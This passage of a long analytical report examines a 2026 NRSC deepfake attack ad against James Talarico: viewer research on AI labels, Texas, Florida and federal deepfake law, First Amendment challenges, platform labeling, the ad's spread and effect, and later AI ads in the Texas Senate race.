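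When viewers penalize disclosure, advertisers have a motive to make the label small. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) makes a similar point about social media, where some studies find that people engage less with labeled content, which could discourage its makers from disclosing. There is no evidence that the NRSC reasoned this way.

Results from one kind of political deepfake may not apply to another. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they are realistic and whether they flatter or attack their subject. Realistic attacks, termed "darkfakes," made up only 11.6 percent of its sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election. The Talarico ad looks like a darkfake but sounds partly like a joke, whereas the experiments on warnings mostly used serious confessions and accusations.

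### One label over real posts and invented remarks

Most experiments on deepfakes give participants a statement that is false from start to finish, so anyone who rejects all of it is right. The Talarico ad puts real posts and invented remarks under a single label that doesn't distinguish between them. A viewer could interpret it in several ways:

| How the viewer takes the label | The real posts | The invented remarks |
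|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice it | Rightly believes that Talarico wrote them | Wrongly believes that he made them |
| "All of this is made up" | Wrongly doubts them | Rightly rejects them |
| "AI made the picture, but the words are his" | Rightly believes that he wrote them | Wrongly believes that he made them |

None of these viewers ends up with an accurate picture. The wording of the NRSC's press release encouraged the third interpretation.

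There is good evidence that AI labels can make people doubt true claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested image labels on more than 1,300 people. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, the labels made people more skeptical of claims that came with AI-generated images, whether the claims were true or false. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar problem with text. A representative sample of British adults read an article with or without an AI label, and those who saw the label thought the article was less accurate.

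People can also apply a label to material it was not meant to cover. One participant in the study by Adena and colleagues saw the caption under the AI image and concluded that AI had written the whole article, which was a real one from a reputable outlet. A viewer of the Talarico ad could make the same mistake about the posts, and it would be more understandable because the ad has no caption saying that the label applies only to the picture.

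Even with accurate labels, viewers may later confuse real statements with fake ones. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports an experiment in which people watched accurately labeled real and fake videos of Joe Biden and later tried to remember which statements were real. They were right about 94 percent of the fake statements but only 84 percent of the real ones, and they more often remembered real statements as fake than the reverse. People who disliked Biden did better, possibly because they had listened more critically. If that holds for Talarico, his supporters would be the most likely to confuse what he wrote with what the NRSC invented.

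Doubt about whether the posts were real would have unfairly helped Talarico and hurt the committee, which wanted voters to believe that he wrote them. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals are fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The tactic works better against written reports than against video, and the posts are written. Talarico didn't try it, since he had openly discussed his old statements with reporters. But when Ennis complained about "deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans," a fair description of the ad, some listeners may have assumed that the quotations were fake too.

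Viewers could also make the opposite mistake and trust the invented remarks because the posts are genuine. Researchers have studied this mistake less, and none of these experiments tested a fake that mixed a person's real statements with invented approval of them. It seems the more likely of the two mistakes among people who look up the posts, because finding them could suggest that the label refers only to the footage.

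A more informative notice could still have been short, such as "AI video. The posts are real, but the comments between them are invented." The committee could also have shown a notice on screen during each invented remark.

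## What the law and the platforms required

Neither Texas nor federal law required the NRSC to label the ad as AI-generated. Texas has a criminal law against political deepfakes, but it applies only near an election, and the ad came out 237 days before the November election.

### The Texas deepfake law

Under section 255.004 of the Texas *Election Code*, in force since 2019, anyone who makes a "deep fake video" to hurt a candidate or sway a vote commits a crime by releasing it, or having someone else release it, "within 30 days of an election." The law defines such a video as one made "with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that "did not occur in reality." A violation is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover a fake made with a lookalike and ordinary editing software.

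| Element of the offense | Does the ad meet it? |
|---|---|
| Appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Yes; Talarico never recorded this reading |
| Intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | Almost certainly, since it is an attack ad |
| Intent to deceive | Disputed |
| Publication within 30 days of an election | No, on the usual reading |

The label alone would not have been a defense, because Texas, Maryland and Minnesota prohibit certain election deepfakes even when they carry an AI warning, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). But the label would matter as evidence of intent. A committee that announces its use of AI in a press release and prints "AI GENERATED" in the picture can argue that it didn't mean to deceive anyone. A prosecutor could answer that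 the label was faintest while the fake Talarico was speaking, and that the committee made up some of what he said. The committee would probably have won this argument, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The NRSC never had to make that argument, because the Republican runoff was still 76 days away. The law's window is 30 days "of" an election, not "before" one, so read literally it covers the ad, which came out eight days after the March 3 primary. But Dale and Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, both describe the window as the period before an election, and an ad can't influence a vote that is already over. A prosecutor could reply that intent to injure a candidate is enough, but it would be a strange case to bring.

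In September, a dispute arose over when the 30-day window opens. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office about two ads in which Republican incumbent Dan Patrick's campaign used AI-generated videos of her. Leggio (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*, reports that she pointed to the start of early voting on October 19, exactly 30 days after she filed, and to the mail ballots about to go out. Patrick's spokesman called the videos "an obvious parody" and said the campaign had not published them within 30 days of the election. The campaign took them down the next day. Even if early voting counts as the election, the NRSC's ad came out more than six months before the window opened.

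The NRSC could have faced a similar complaint if it had promoted the ad again in October. The section doesn't address whether simply leaving a March post online would count as publishing it in October, so that case is less clear.

#### Does it cover a US Senate race?

The Texas law, Section 255.004, refers to "a candidate" and "an election" without limiting either to state races, and neither Dale nor Tuquero mentions an exception for federal races. Louisiana's 2026 law on AI in campaign ads, by contrast, expressly excludes candidates for federal office. However, Common Dreams (2026) reported in June that the Texas law applies only to state races, which would mean it doesn't cover ads about Talarico's Senate campaign.

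Common Dreams may still be right, because a limit could come from general provisions elsewhere in the Texas code or from federal law, which overrides some state rules on federal campaigns. This ad was outside the window either way, but the answer would matter a good deal for one released in October.

#### The Stafford case

Texas's highest criminal court has already struck down subsection (b) of the same section for violating the First Amendment, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024). That subsection prohibits knowingly misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. John Stafford, a Democratic activist, was charged under it over text messages that appeared to come from Republican candidates in a local race. The state had argued that the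 law only barred people from misidentifying themselves and didn't force them to identify themselves, according to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's summary, *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex parte*.

The deepfake offense requires the same intent to injure or influence, so it may be vulnerable too. But it is narrower because it also requires an intent to deceive and applies for only 30 days. The decision about subsection (b) doesn't settle whether that is narrow enough.

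### Attempts to strengthen the law

Texas legislators had been trying to extend the 30-day window for years. In 2023, Johnson's *S.B. No. 1044* proposed a 90-day period, which could arguably have covered the NRSC's ad because of the May runoff. In 2025, González's *H.B. No. 401* proposed deleting the limit.

Talarico's own *H.B. No. 2795* would have made it a crime to publish a deepfake video at any time of year with intent to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence an election. It also created a lesser offense for altered still images, with a defense for clear labels and an exemption for satire, neither of which applied to videos. Had the bill passed, it would have taken effect six months before the ad. The NRSC could not have relied on its label as a defense, though a prosecutor would still have had to prove intent to deceive. FastDemocracy's *HB 2795* (2025) shows no action on the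 bill after Talarico filed it on February 13, 2025.

A disclosure bill by Dade Phelan, a Republican former speaker of the Texas House, got much further. Phelan had been through a primary full of false mailers and ads. In The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025), he recalls that voters became so confused that some refused to believe Trump's real endorsement of Phelan's opponent.

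Phelan's House Bill 366, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to required disclosures on certain political advertising*, would have covered candidates, officeholders, political committees, and anyone else who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period or took payment to publish such ads. If an ad showed a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct that "did not occur in reality," it would have needed a disclosure saying so, in a font, size and color chosen by the Texas Ethics Commission. The bill had no 30-day window and did not require proof of intent to deceive.

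If the bill applied to federal races, the NRSC would have had to comply, and its "AI GENERATED" label might not have been enough. The label disclosed the use of AI, but viewers had to work out for themselves that Talarico never made the recording. A notice that the recording did not occur in reality would at least have made viewers less likely to think AI had only touched up the picture.

Opponents objected mainly to how much else the bill covered. *2025 the year Texas lawmakers tried to criminalize political memes*, published by the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard, argues that the wording covered cartoons, basic Photoshop edits and parody. Representative Shelley Luther asked whether someone could go to jail for a year over a cartoon, and Phelan replied, "All you have to do is disclose it." Critics also feared that the bill could apply to activists who had spent $100 on something unrelated.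 The Ethics Commission's general counsel acknowledged that the law could apply to social media posts.

These are reasonable complaints about the drafting, since the bill had no exemption for satire like the one Talarico had written for images. They are much weaker for a national party committee, which already puts its name on its ads and has lawyers to read the rules.

The House passed Phelan's bill by 102 votes to 40 on April 30, 2025. It then "quietly died" in the Senate, as Texas Scorecard puts it, and BillTrack50's *TX HB366* (2025) lists it as dead on June 2. In March, the Senate had unanimously passed a different deepfake bill by Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Republican, but that bill had no House hearing scheduled when the House approved Phelan's. Neither bill became law. The Texas Tribune's *Once again, Texas Legislature unlikely to pass ethics legislation this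 year* (2025) had described ethics bills in general as unlikely to pass. The Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the next chance would come in 2027.

### The label under Florida's rules

Most states with election deepfake laws allow the videos if they carry a notice. In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with such laws, 28 of which required disclosure, the Kansas Press Association reports. Florida's law is a good test for the NRSC's label because it sets the wording, size and duration. The Florida Statutes' *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024) applies when AI content in a political ad appears to show a real person doing something that didn't happen, and its maker intended to injure a candidate. An ad like this one about a Florida candidate would fit that description.

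| Florida's requirement for a video | The Talarico ad | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The words "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)" | "AI GENERATED" | No |
| Clearly readable throughout | On screen for almost the whole ad, but mostly faint | No |
| At least 4 percent of the picture's height | Small; no published measurement | Probably not |
| At least three seconds of spoken notice at the beginning or end of any audio | None in the published transcript | No |

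In a video 1,080 pixels high, 4 percent of the height is about 43 pixels, so anyone with the original file could check whether the label was large enough. Even if it was, its wording would not meet the requirement. In Florida, leaving out the required disclaimer is a first-degree misdemeanor, and anyone can file a complaint and get an expedited hearing.

Florida's rules would have made the notice far easier to see and hear, but would not have cleared up the confusion between the real posts and the invented remarks. Florida's phrase "in whole or in part" is, if anything, vaguer than the NRSC's two words, because it leaves open whether AI made everything in the ad or only the background.

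### Federal rules

No federal statute deals specifically with deepfakes in campaign ads. The closest rule is a ban on fraudulently misrepresenting campaign authority, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces. In July 2023 the FEC received a petition asking it to clarify that the ban covers deceptive AI content (FEC, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads*, 2024). In September 2024 it voted not to write new regulations (FEC, *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Instead it issued an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), under which the ban applies "irrespective of the technology used," according to the FEC's summary.

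The ban does little about an ad like the NRSC's because it is aimed at people who pretend to speak for a candidate or party they don't represent. One part covers federal candidates and their employees or agents, and another covers people who use the pretense to raise money. The NRSC made Talarico appear to say words it had chosen, but it didn't pretend to be his campaign, since it put its logo on the ad and announced it under its own name.

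The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* notes that the FEC's decision required no new disclaimers. Discussion at the commission's meeting suggested most commissioners thought they lacked authority to go further without new legislation. The Federal Communications Commission proposed its own AI rules for political ads in July 2024, but they covered licensees such as broadcasters, and the NRSC released this ad online.

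The FEC couldn't have acted in March 2026 anyway, because it had lacked a quorum since May 1, 2025. It normally has six commissioners and needs four for a quorum. The FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), a court filing, shows that President Trump had announced two nominees a month before the ad but both nominations were still pending on April 6. At the end of April, Broussard (2026), in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, was still urging the Senate to act.

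So the committee seems to have been right that it had stayed within the law, at least under the Texas and federal rules. The ad prompted calls to change those rules. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, posted that deepfakes like this were "dangerous and wrong" and called for protections for everyone who might be targeted, not only politicians. Dale reports that members of both parties had asked for federal legislation or regulation, and that opponents had objected on First Amendment grounds.

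### The First Amendment objection

American courts are especially protective of political speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false.

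A federal judge applied this test to Hawaii's deepfake law on January 30, 2026, about six weeks before the ad came out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) describes the case, which the satire site The Babylon Bee brought. From February to November of election years, Hawaii prohibited distributing deceptive deepfake ads with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances. A disclaimer made them legal, but it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest text in the video. The NRSC's label would have failed the size requirement because the text of the posts shown on screen is larger.

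Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law. She reasoned that defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, typically require actual harm, while the law required only a risk of harm. She also found the standard too vague, since speakers had to guess how officials would judge that risk. Finally, she found that the state hadn't shown that milder measures would fail, such as answering the fakes publicly, teaching voters to recognize them, or enforcing existing laws.

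Hawaii's expert argued that deepfakes are realistic and "sticky", and that they spread too fast for a reply to catch up. The experiments on warnings partly support this, because people who knew a video was fake often still believed what it showed. The Babylon Bee's expert answered that written misinformation also sticks and spreads. That may be true, but Dan's experiment suggests that fake video does more damage than fake text.

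In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, published a week after the ad, Calvert (2026) welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire. He notes that Park accepted Hawaii's compelling interest in protecting its elections, so her objection was to the method. He also relies on a 1988 Supreme Court decision that protected *Hustler* magazine's parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell in a mock liqueur ad.

The *Hustler* case doesn't fit the NRSC's ad well. Few readers could have taken the Falwell parody for a real interview, but Farid doubted that most people would immediately know the Talarico ad was fake. The committee also defended the ad as Talarico's real words rather than as a parody.

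The argument for answering speech with more speech fits much better. Calvert quotes the classic statement of it, from the 1927 case *Whitney v. California*, which recommends more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. Talarico had almost eight months, a large online following and national reporters ready to explain the fake. A candidate targeted by the same ad on the last weekend of October would have had almost no time to respond. The short window that made the Texas law useless here is therefore probably one of the law's better defenses in court.

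Relying on existing laws, as Park suggested, would not have helped Talarico much. To win a defamation case, a public figure has to show that the speaker knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The NRSC knew that Talarico hadn't said "So true, so true," but it could argue that any damage came from the posts, which he did write.

By September, 33 states had laws on AI election content, according to a paper abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026). Federal courts had by then permanently blocked two California laws, in rulings now on appeal, and had temporarily stopped Montana from enforcing its law against the people who challenged it. Huang and Liu conclude that First Amendment doctrine dooms most of the existing statutes. The California appeals could prove that conclusion too pessimistic, but the NRSC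 would have had a serious constitutional defense in almost any state.

*Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) argues that a dishonest campaign can evade a law that defines AI narrowly by switching to another tool, while a law that defines it broadly also covers ordinary photo editing. Texas largely avoided this problem in 2019 by defining a deepfake by what it appears to show.

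### X and YouTube

No law required a further warning to viewers, so the platforms could decide whether to add one. Phelan's bill would have exempted internet services from liability for other people's ads. California, by contrast, had passed a law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Elon Musk's company X challenged that law, and Judge John Mendez ruled against the state in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

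In 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content so that it could tell viewers. X has had a policy against synthetic media that may deceive people and lead to harm, which gives the company wide discretion over what counts as harm.

NPR reported that YouTube displayed its own label with the Schumer ad. The label read "Altered or synthetic content," with the explanation that "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated." X left the committee's post up, and NPR doesn't mention any platform label there. Without one, viewers on X would have seen only the committee's own small, transparent "AI GENERATED" label in the corner.

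It is unclear whether either service labeled the Talarico ad. Dale timed the committee's own label to within seconds but doesn't mention one from X or YouTube. If the NRSC made the same disclosure to YouTube that it presumably made in October, viewers there would have seen the same notice.

That notice would have been somewhat better, since it mentions the sound as well as the picture and appears in readable type. But it would have stayed on YouTube, so a copy downloaded and posted elsewhere would have carried only the label the NRSC had put in the picture.

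## How the ad was released, how far it spread and whether it worked

The NRSC showed the ad to the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, before anyone else. The Examiner published its exclusive at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, March 11, under a headline about Senate Republicans using "James Talarico's words against him." The same day, the committee posted the ad on its X account and issued a press release with the transcript and a link to the video.

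This is an ordinary way to launch a political video. An exclusive gives one outlet a reason to cover the video at once, and the first story then tends to be about the attack rather than complaints about it. A press release with a transcript lets other reporters quote the ad without transcribing it. The plan worked reasonably well here, since the Examiner quoted three of the posts and the committee's statement. But the Examiner's headline called the video a deepfake, so the technique was part of the story from the first evening.

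The Texas Tribune (2026) mentioned the ad that week near the top of a long article about Republican attacks on Talarico. Dale examined the video much more closely in a CNN report the same week. The Bulwark published Flugrath's essay a week later, and later in March a Reuters story about midterm deepfakes opened with the ad.

By summer the ad had become a stock example of a political deepfake. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described it in June: "The posts were real. Talarico reading them was not." But a newer deepfake of Talarico was already overshadowing it. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) called that ad, which shows him singing in a dress, the highest-profile example.

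### Views and spending

Neither the NRSC nor the outlets that covered the ad in March seem to have published a view count, so the size of its audience is unknown. Its paid reach is also undocumented. The NRSC called the video a "digital ad," but campaigns use that term for both videos they pay to place and videos they only post, and the press release doesn't mention buying ad space.

Public records could help settle the second question. Meta and Google publish libraries of the political ads that run on their services, with rough figures for spending and impressions, and the NRSC reports its spending to the Federal Election Commission. Those filings would probably be less useful, because they tend to name the company that was paid rather than the ad. None of these records would include unpaid views on X.

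Some comparable videos and posts have at least one published figure:

| Video or post | Published reach | Published spending |
|---|---|---|
| NRSC's Schumer ad, October 2025 | Almost 500,000 views on X by the first afternoon | None |
| NRSC's Talarico ad, March 2026 | None | None |
| Republican National Committee post about Talarico, March 2026 | 1.3 million views on X by June | None |
| Six Citizens for Sanity AI ads about Talarico, June 2026 | About 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22 | "Six figures" for the campaign with the song |

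These numbers are a poor way to rank the videos. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so one person can account for several, and X and Facebook count them differently. The Talarico ad could have done better or worse than any of the others.

The Republican National Committee's post is a useful comparison because it evidently reached a large audience with a dishonestly shortened quotation, not a deepfake. Common Dreams (2026) describes how the post trimmed a 2023 podcast interview. Asked what he loved besides family and friends, Talarico had named the transgender children "who showed up yesterday at the state Capitol" to speak up for themselves. The post cut his answer to "Trans children."

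Even an exact view count for the NRSC's ad wouldn't show how many Texas voters had watched it. News coverage of the ad reached well beyond Texas. A California television station republished Dale's report on its website, and Pakistan's Express Tribune carried the Reuters story.

### How outrage helps an ad to spread

Organic reach means views that come from followers, sharing and news coverage rather than bought advertising space, so a committee that relies on it pays only to make the video. Followers see the post first. Supporters then share it because they enjoy it, and opponents share it to condemn it. Once the argument over the ad is big enough, reporters cover it, and they have to repeat some of the ad to explain the dispute.

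Dale wrote that the NRSC, like others, "sees little downside" to deepfakes because outrage and critical news stories still bring attention to the ad and its message. He didn't attribute this account of the committee's thinking to a named official, but it is plausible given that the committee had told critics of the Schumer ad to adapt or clutch their pearls.

By this reasoning, critics can't correct a deepfake without making more people aware of it.

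But people who learned about the ad from the news saw something different from people who watched it in a feed. Dale says in the first sentence that the Talarico in the video is fake. The Tribune printed several of the posts with the context that the committee had cut, including the mass shootings and the sports bill. Those readers saw the quotations, as the NRSC wanted, but they also learned that the video was fabricated or why Talarico wrote the posts. Coverage may therefore have spread the posts much further than it spread the deception. That helped the committee if its main aim was to publicize the posts, but less so if it wanted Texans to feel that they had watched Talarico gloat.

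Kreps, the Cornell professor, told Dale that she expected synthetic media to become routine in both parties because of "competitive boundary-pushing," in which one campaign demonstrates a tactic and others adopt it for fear of falling behind. By the autumn, Republicans had used it far more than Democrats, at least in the ads that voters saw.

### How Talarico's campaign and other critics replied

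Ennis, Talarico's spokesman, told the Examiner that Cornyn, Paxton and "the billionaires who prop them up" were scared of a campaign that would "take power back for working people." He gave Dale a version of the same answer that added the complaint about deepfakes. The campaign declined to answer the Tribune's questions and referred it to Talarico's victory speech, in which he had predicted that powerful people would "throw everything they have at us."

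Ennis blamed Cornyn and Paxton for an ad the NRSC had made, but his answer kept attention on the two men Talarico might face in November.

Ennis's response also avoided the posts. This was probably sensible, because explaining why Talarico called God non-binary would have meant repeating that he did. But Ennis also didn't point out that Talarico had never said "So true" or "I love this one too," an easy and accurate correction that Dale and Common Dreams made instead.

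Senator Andy Kim, the New Jersey Democrat who called for national protections, also objected to the method but did not address the posts. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the ad "a disgrace" and said the NRSC should take it down immediately, but there is no report that it did.

### The claims that such ads work or fail

The source familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents had said. Taken literally, this is a claim about attention, which a video can draw without changing anyone's vote. The Schumer ad supports the claim, but "consistently" doesn't fit the committee's earlier AI ads, which had drawn far fewer views. Dale's report includes no figures from the source on votes, opinions or donations.

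Flugrath argued the opposite in The Bulwark, writing that the Schumer ad may have drawn views on X, but that didn't mean it had changed minds. He cited an NBC News poll from a week after the ad, in which 52 percent of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the government shutdown and 42 percent blamed Democrats.

He is right about views, but the poll can't show that the ad failed, because it measured opinion after the ad ran. Without the ad, the share of voters blaming Republicans might have been 53 percent, or 51 percent. By then the shutdown had lasted more than three weeks. Voters had heard about it from both parties and the news, and some had missed paychecks.

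The ad's audience was also much too small for a national poll to detect any effect on viewers, whether persuasion or backlash. About 155 million Americans voted in 2024. Even if each of the first half million views came from a different voter, and all of those voters switched from blaming Republicans to blaming Democrats, the share blaming each party would have moved by about a third of a percentage point, far less than a poll's margin of error.

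Flugrath also cites Talarico's response when Senate Republicans shared a clip of him saying "Christ is the immigrant deported without due process." Talarico reposted it with the words "I approve this message," and his post did six times as well as theirs. But the clip was real, so the episode doesn't show how he could handle a fake. The comparison also relies on numbers from X, which, when they favored Republicans, Flugrath had just dismissed as a poor guide to what voters think.

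He makes a better argument from the content of the ad. By having Talarico read his posts at length, he says, Republicans "cut a trailer for Talarico's core values" and let him tell a moral story in his own words. The passage about business cards could well help Talarico with viewers who already agree that transgender Texans should feel welcome at the Capitol, though the committee was presumably aiming at other viewers. Flugrath advised Talarico to stand by the words, but Talarico was already telling interviewers that he would probably have put them differently.

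Testing the ad properly would take an experiment. A researcher could randomly divide a sample of Texas voters into three equal groups, show one the ad, another the same posts as plain text and the third something unrelated, then compare their opinions of Talarico a few weeks later. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the deepfake, and the difference between the second and third would be the effect of the posts. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments used the most similar method, but their deepfakes showed invented people.

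### Later ads with invented scenes

In June, Citizens for Sanity, which spent $93 million attacking Democrats in 2022 according to Common Dreams, posted six ads that used AI to mock Talarico. The group paid to promote one of them, a 15-second song parody that gave no indication it was made with AI. Paxton's campaign had released an AI attack ad by September 11, when Asch covered it for the public radio program Texas Standard in *Ken Paxton put out an AI-generated attack ad* (2026).

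The later ads still started from things that Talarico had said, but they used them very differently:

| Ad | What it took from Talarico | What it invented |
|---|---|---|
| NRSC, March | Five passages from his posts, word for word | The reading, and his pleasure in it |
| Citizens for Sanity, song | His 2023 remark about loving the children at the Capitol | The dress, the song and his support for "changing the gender of all your offspring" |
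| Citizens for Sanity, preacher | "God is nonbinary," on a sign around his neck | A disheveled Talarico preaching in the middle of a street |
| Citizens for Sanity, border | The welcome mat, without the lock on the door | Talarico rolling out the mat as men with tattoos and guns cheer |
| Paxton | His statement that God is non-binary | Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon |

Tuquero checked the Citizens for Sanity ads for PolitiFact and found that some left out context and others exaggerated or misrepresented Talarico's positions. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report, describes Paxton's Bible ad.

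By this comparison, the NRSC's ad was the most careful with Talarico's words but also the easiest to mistake for real footage. Common Dreams thought the song was unlikely to fool most voters but the March ad could influence even savvy ones. A man rolling out a mat for an armed gang is plainly a caricature of a policy. The later ads were more likely to mislead viewers about his positions, while viewers of the NRSC's ad were more likely to form a false memory of having seen him.

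The NRSC's ad came before these but may not have inspired them. Paxton's campaign had already shown a fake Cornyn on a dance floor, and other groups could see how cheap and convincing the tools had become.

Some conservatives disliked this use of AI. After the song came out, Frank DeVito, senior counsel at the right-wing Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" but said that using AI to show an opponent doing something he hadn't done was "not good."

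### Talarico's ads against AI

By June, Ennis was more direct about AI, telling Tuquero that Paxton and special interests were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they couldn't win on the facts. Talarico made the same point in his own ads in the autumn.

Shuham (2026), in the Washington Post article *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a dim warehouse full of television sets playing Republican attack ads. He says he isn't a member of the Chinese Communist Party and doesn't support sex-change surgery for children. He adds that he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another ad, which accuses Paxton of selling off Texas for data centers, carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI." Talarico told NBC that as a legislator he had tried to ban campaign deepfakes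 "because they are misleading."

This approach works much better against the later ads than it would have against the NRSC's. Talarico could look into a camera and truthfully deny the positions that the later ads attributed to him. The March ad quoted his real posts, so the most he could have said was that he wrote them but never recorded or praised them, which is a weaker line for a television ad.

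Shuham reports that about nine in ten of the 1,568 likely voters surveyed by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants called it "completely unacceptable" to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said, even with a disclosure. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, puts the share at 95 percent, presumably because that figure includes people who objected less strongly.

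The question applies to the remarks the NRSC invented but not to the posts. Also, people who disapprove of a tactic don't necessarily vote against the side that uses it, especially if they dislike the other candidate more.

Several Democratic strategists told Shuham that authenticity and the cost of living would matter more than any advantage from synthetic video. More than 1,000 people took a party training group's AI course, which advised candidates not to fake their opponents. Democrats did use AI to draft fundraising emails and to monitor what chatbots told voters about their candidates.

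### How common AI ads became

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of AI ads in the midterms. It identified them by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having staff watch for AI visuals, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). It used spending estimates from AdImpact, a company that monitors political ads.

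| Count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Republican share of the ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the October total, and Greenwood reports the details. Democrats paid for 12 percent of the 220 ads. The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

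These figures are all minimums, since they leave out ads whose use of AI went unnoticed. The comparison with 2024 probably exaggerates the growth a little, because researchers and reporters were watching for AI much more closely in 2026. But better detection could hardly explain most of an increase from $50,000 to $137 million.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total, from nine days after the election, and attributes 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. If this continues Wesleyan's count, the 90 percent more likely refers to spending than to the number of ads, because Republicans already accounted for 88 percent of spending in October. To raise their share of the ads from 81 to 90 percent in just over three weeks, they would have had to release about 200 more while no one else released any.

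The NRSC's ad may be among the 220, since news coverage would have made it easy to find, but if the committee only posted it online, it added nothing to the $137 million. The ads in the count cost an average of more than $600,000 each to run. By the autumn, then, most of the money in AI advertising was going into ads that campaigns paid to show voters, and any attention from outrage was at most an added benefit. In September, undisclosed ads made up 69 percent of the total but 78 percent of the spending, so ads with more money behind them were somewhat less likely to carry a notice.

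### The election result

Talarico beat Paxton by about 12 points on November 3. No Democrat had won a statewide election in Texas since 1994, according to *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026). In March, Governor Abbott had predicted that Talarico and the rest of the Democratic slate would be "annihilated."

Texans elected Talarico with a majority of the vote, despite the NRSC's ad, eight months of Republican attacks based on the same posts, and his statement that "God is non-binary." His win suggests, but does not prove, that the ad failed.

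But the margin reflects everything that happened in the race, so it can't show whether the ad hurt or helped Talarico. The margin would be the same if the ad lost him one point and he would have won by about 13 without it, or if it backfired, gained him one point, and he would have won by about 11 without it.

Other influences on the race were much larger than the ad. The committee had backed Cornyn, and Republican leaders had warned that nominating Paxton could lose them the seat. Paxton won the runoff anyway, with Trump's endorsement. The Texas House had impeached Paxton in 2023, though the state Senate acquitted him, and Cobler describes his campaign as burdened by years of legal and ethical controversies. Had Talarico faced Cornyn, he might have won narrowly or lost with the same ad running, and people would now be drawing the opposite conclusion about whether it worked.

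Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts advertising spending on the Texas Senate race at over $112 million between September 8 and 27, and the project counted another $96 million in the following two weeks. Only 27 percent of the $96 million supported Talarico. An 85-second video from March, with no known budget, would have been a very small part of what Texans saw before they voted.

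His victory despite such lopsided spending might mean that the attacks backfired, as some Democrats had hoped the AI ads would. It might equally mean that voters had made up their minds about Paxton and that nobody's ads mattered much. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence that vote totals don't provide, such as whether people who had seen the AI ads moved toward Talarico more than similar people who hadn't.
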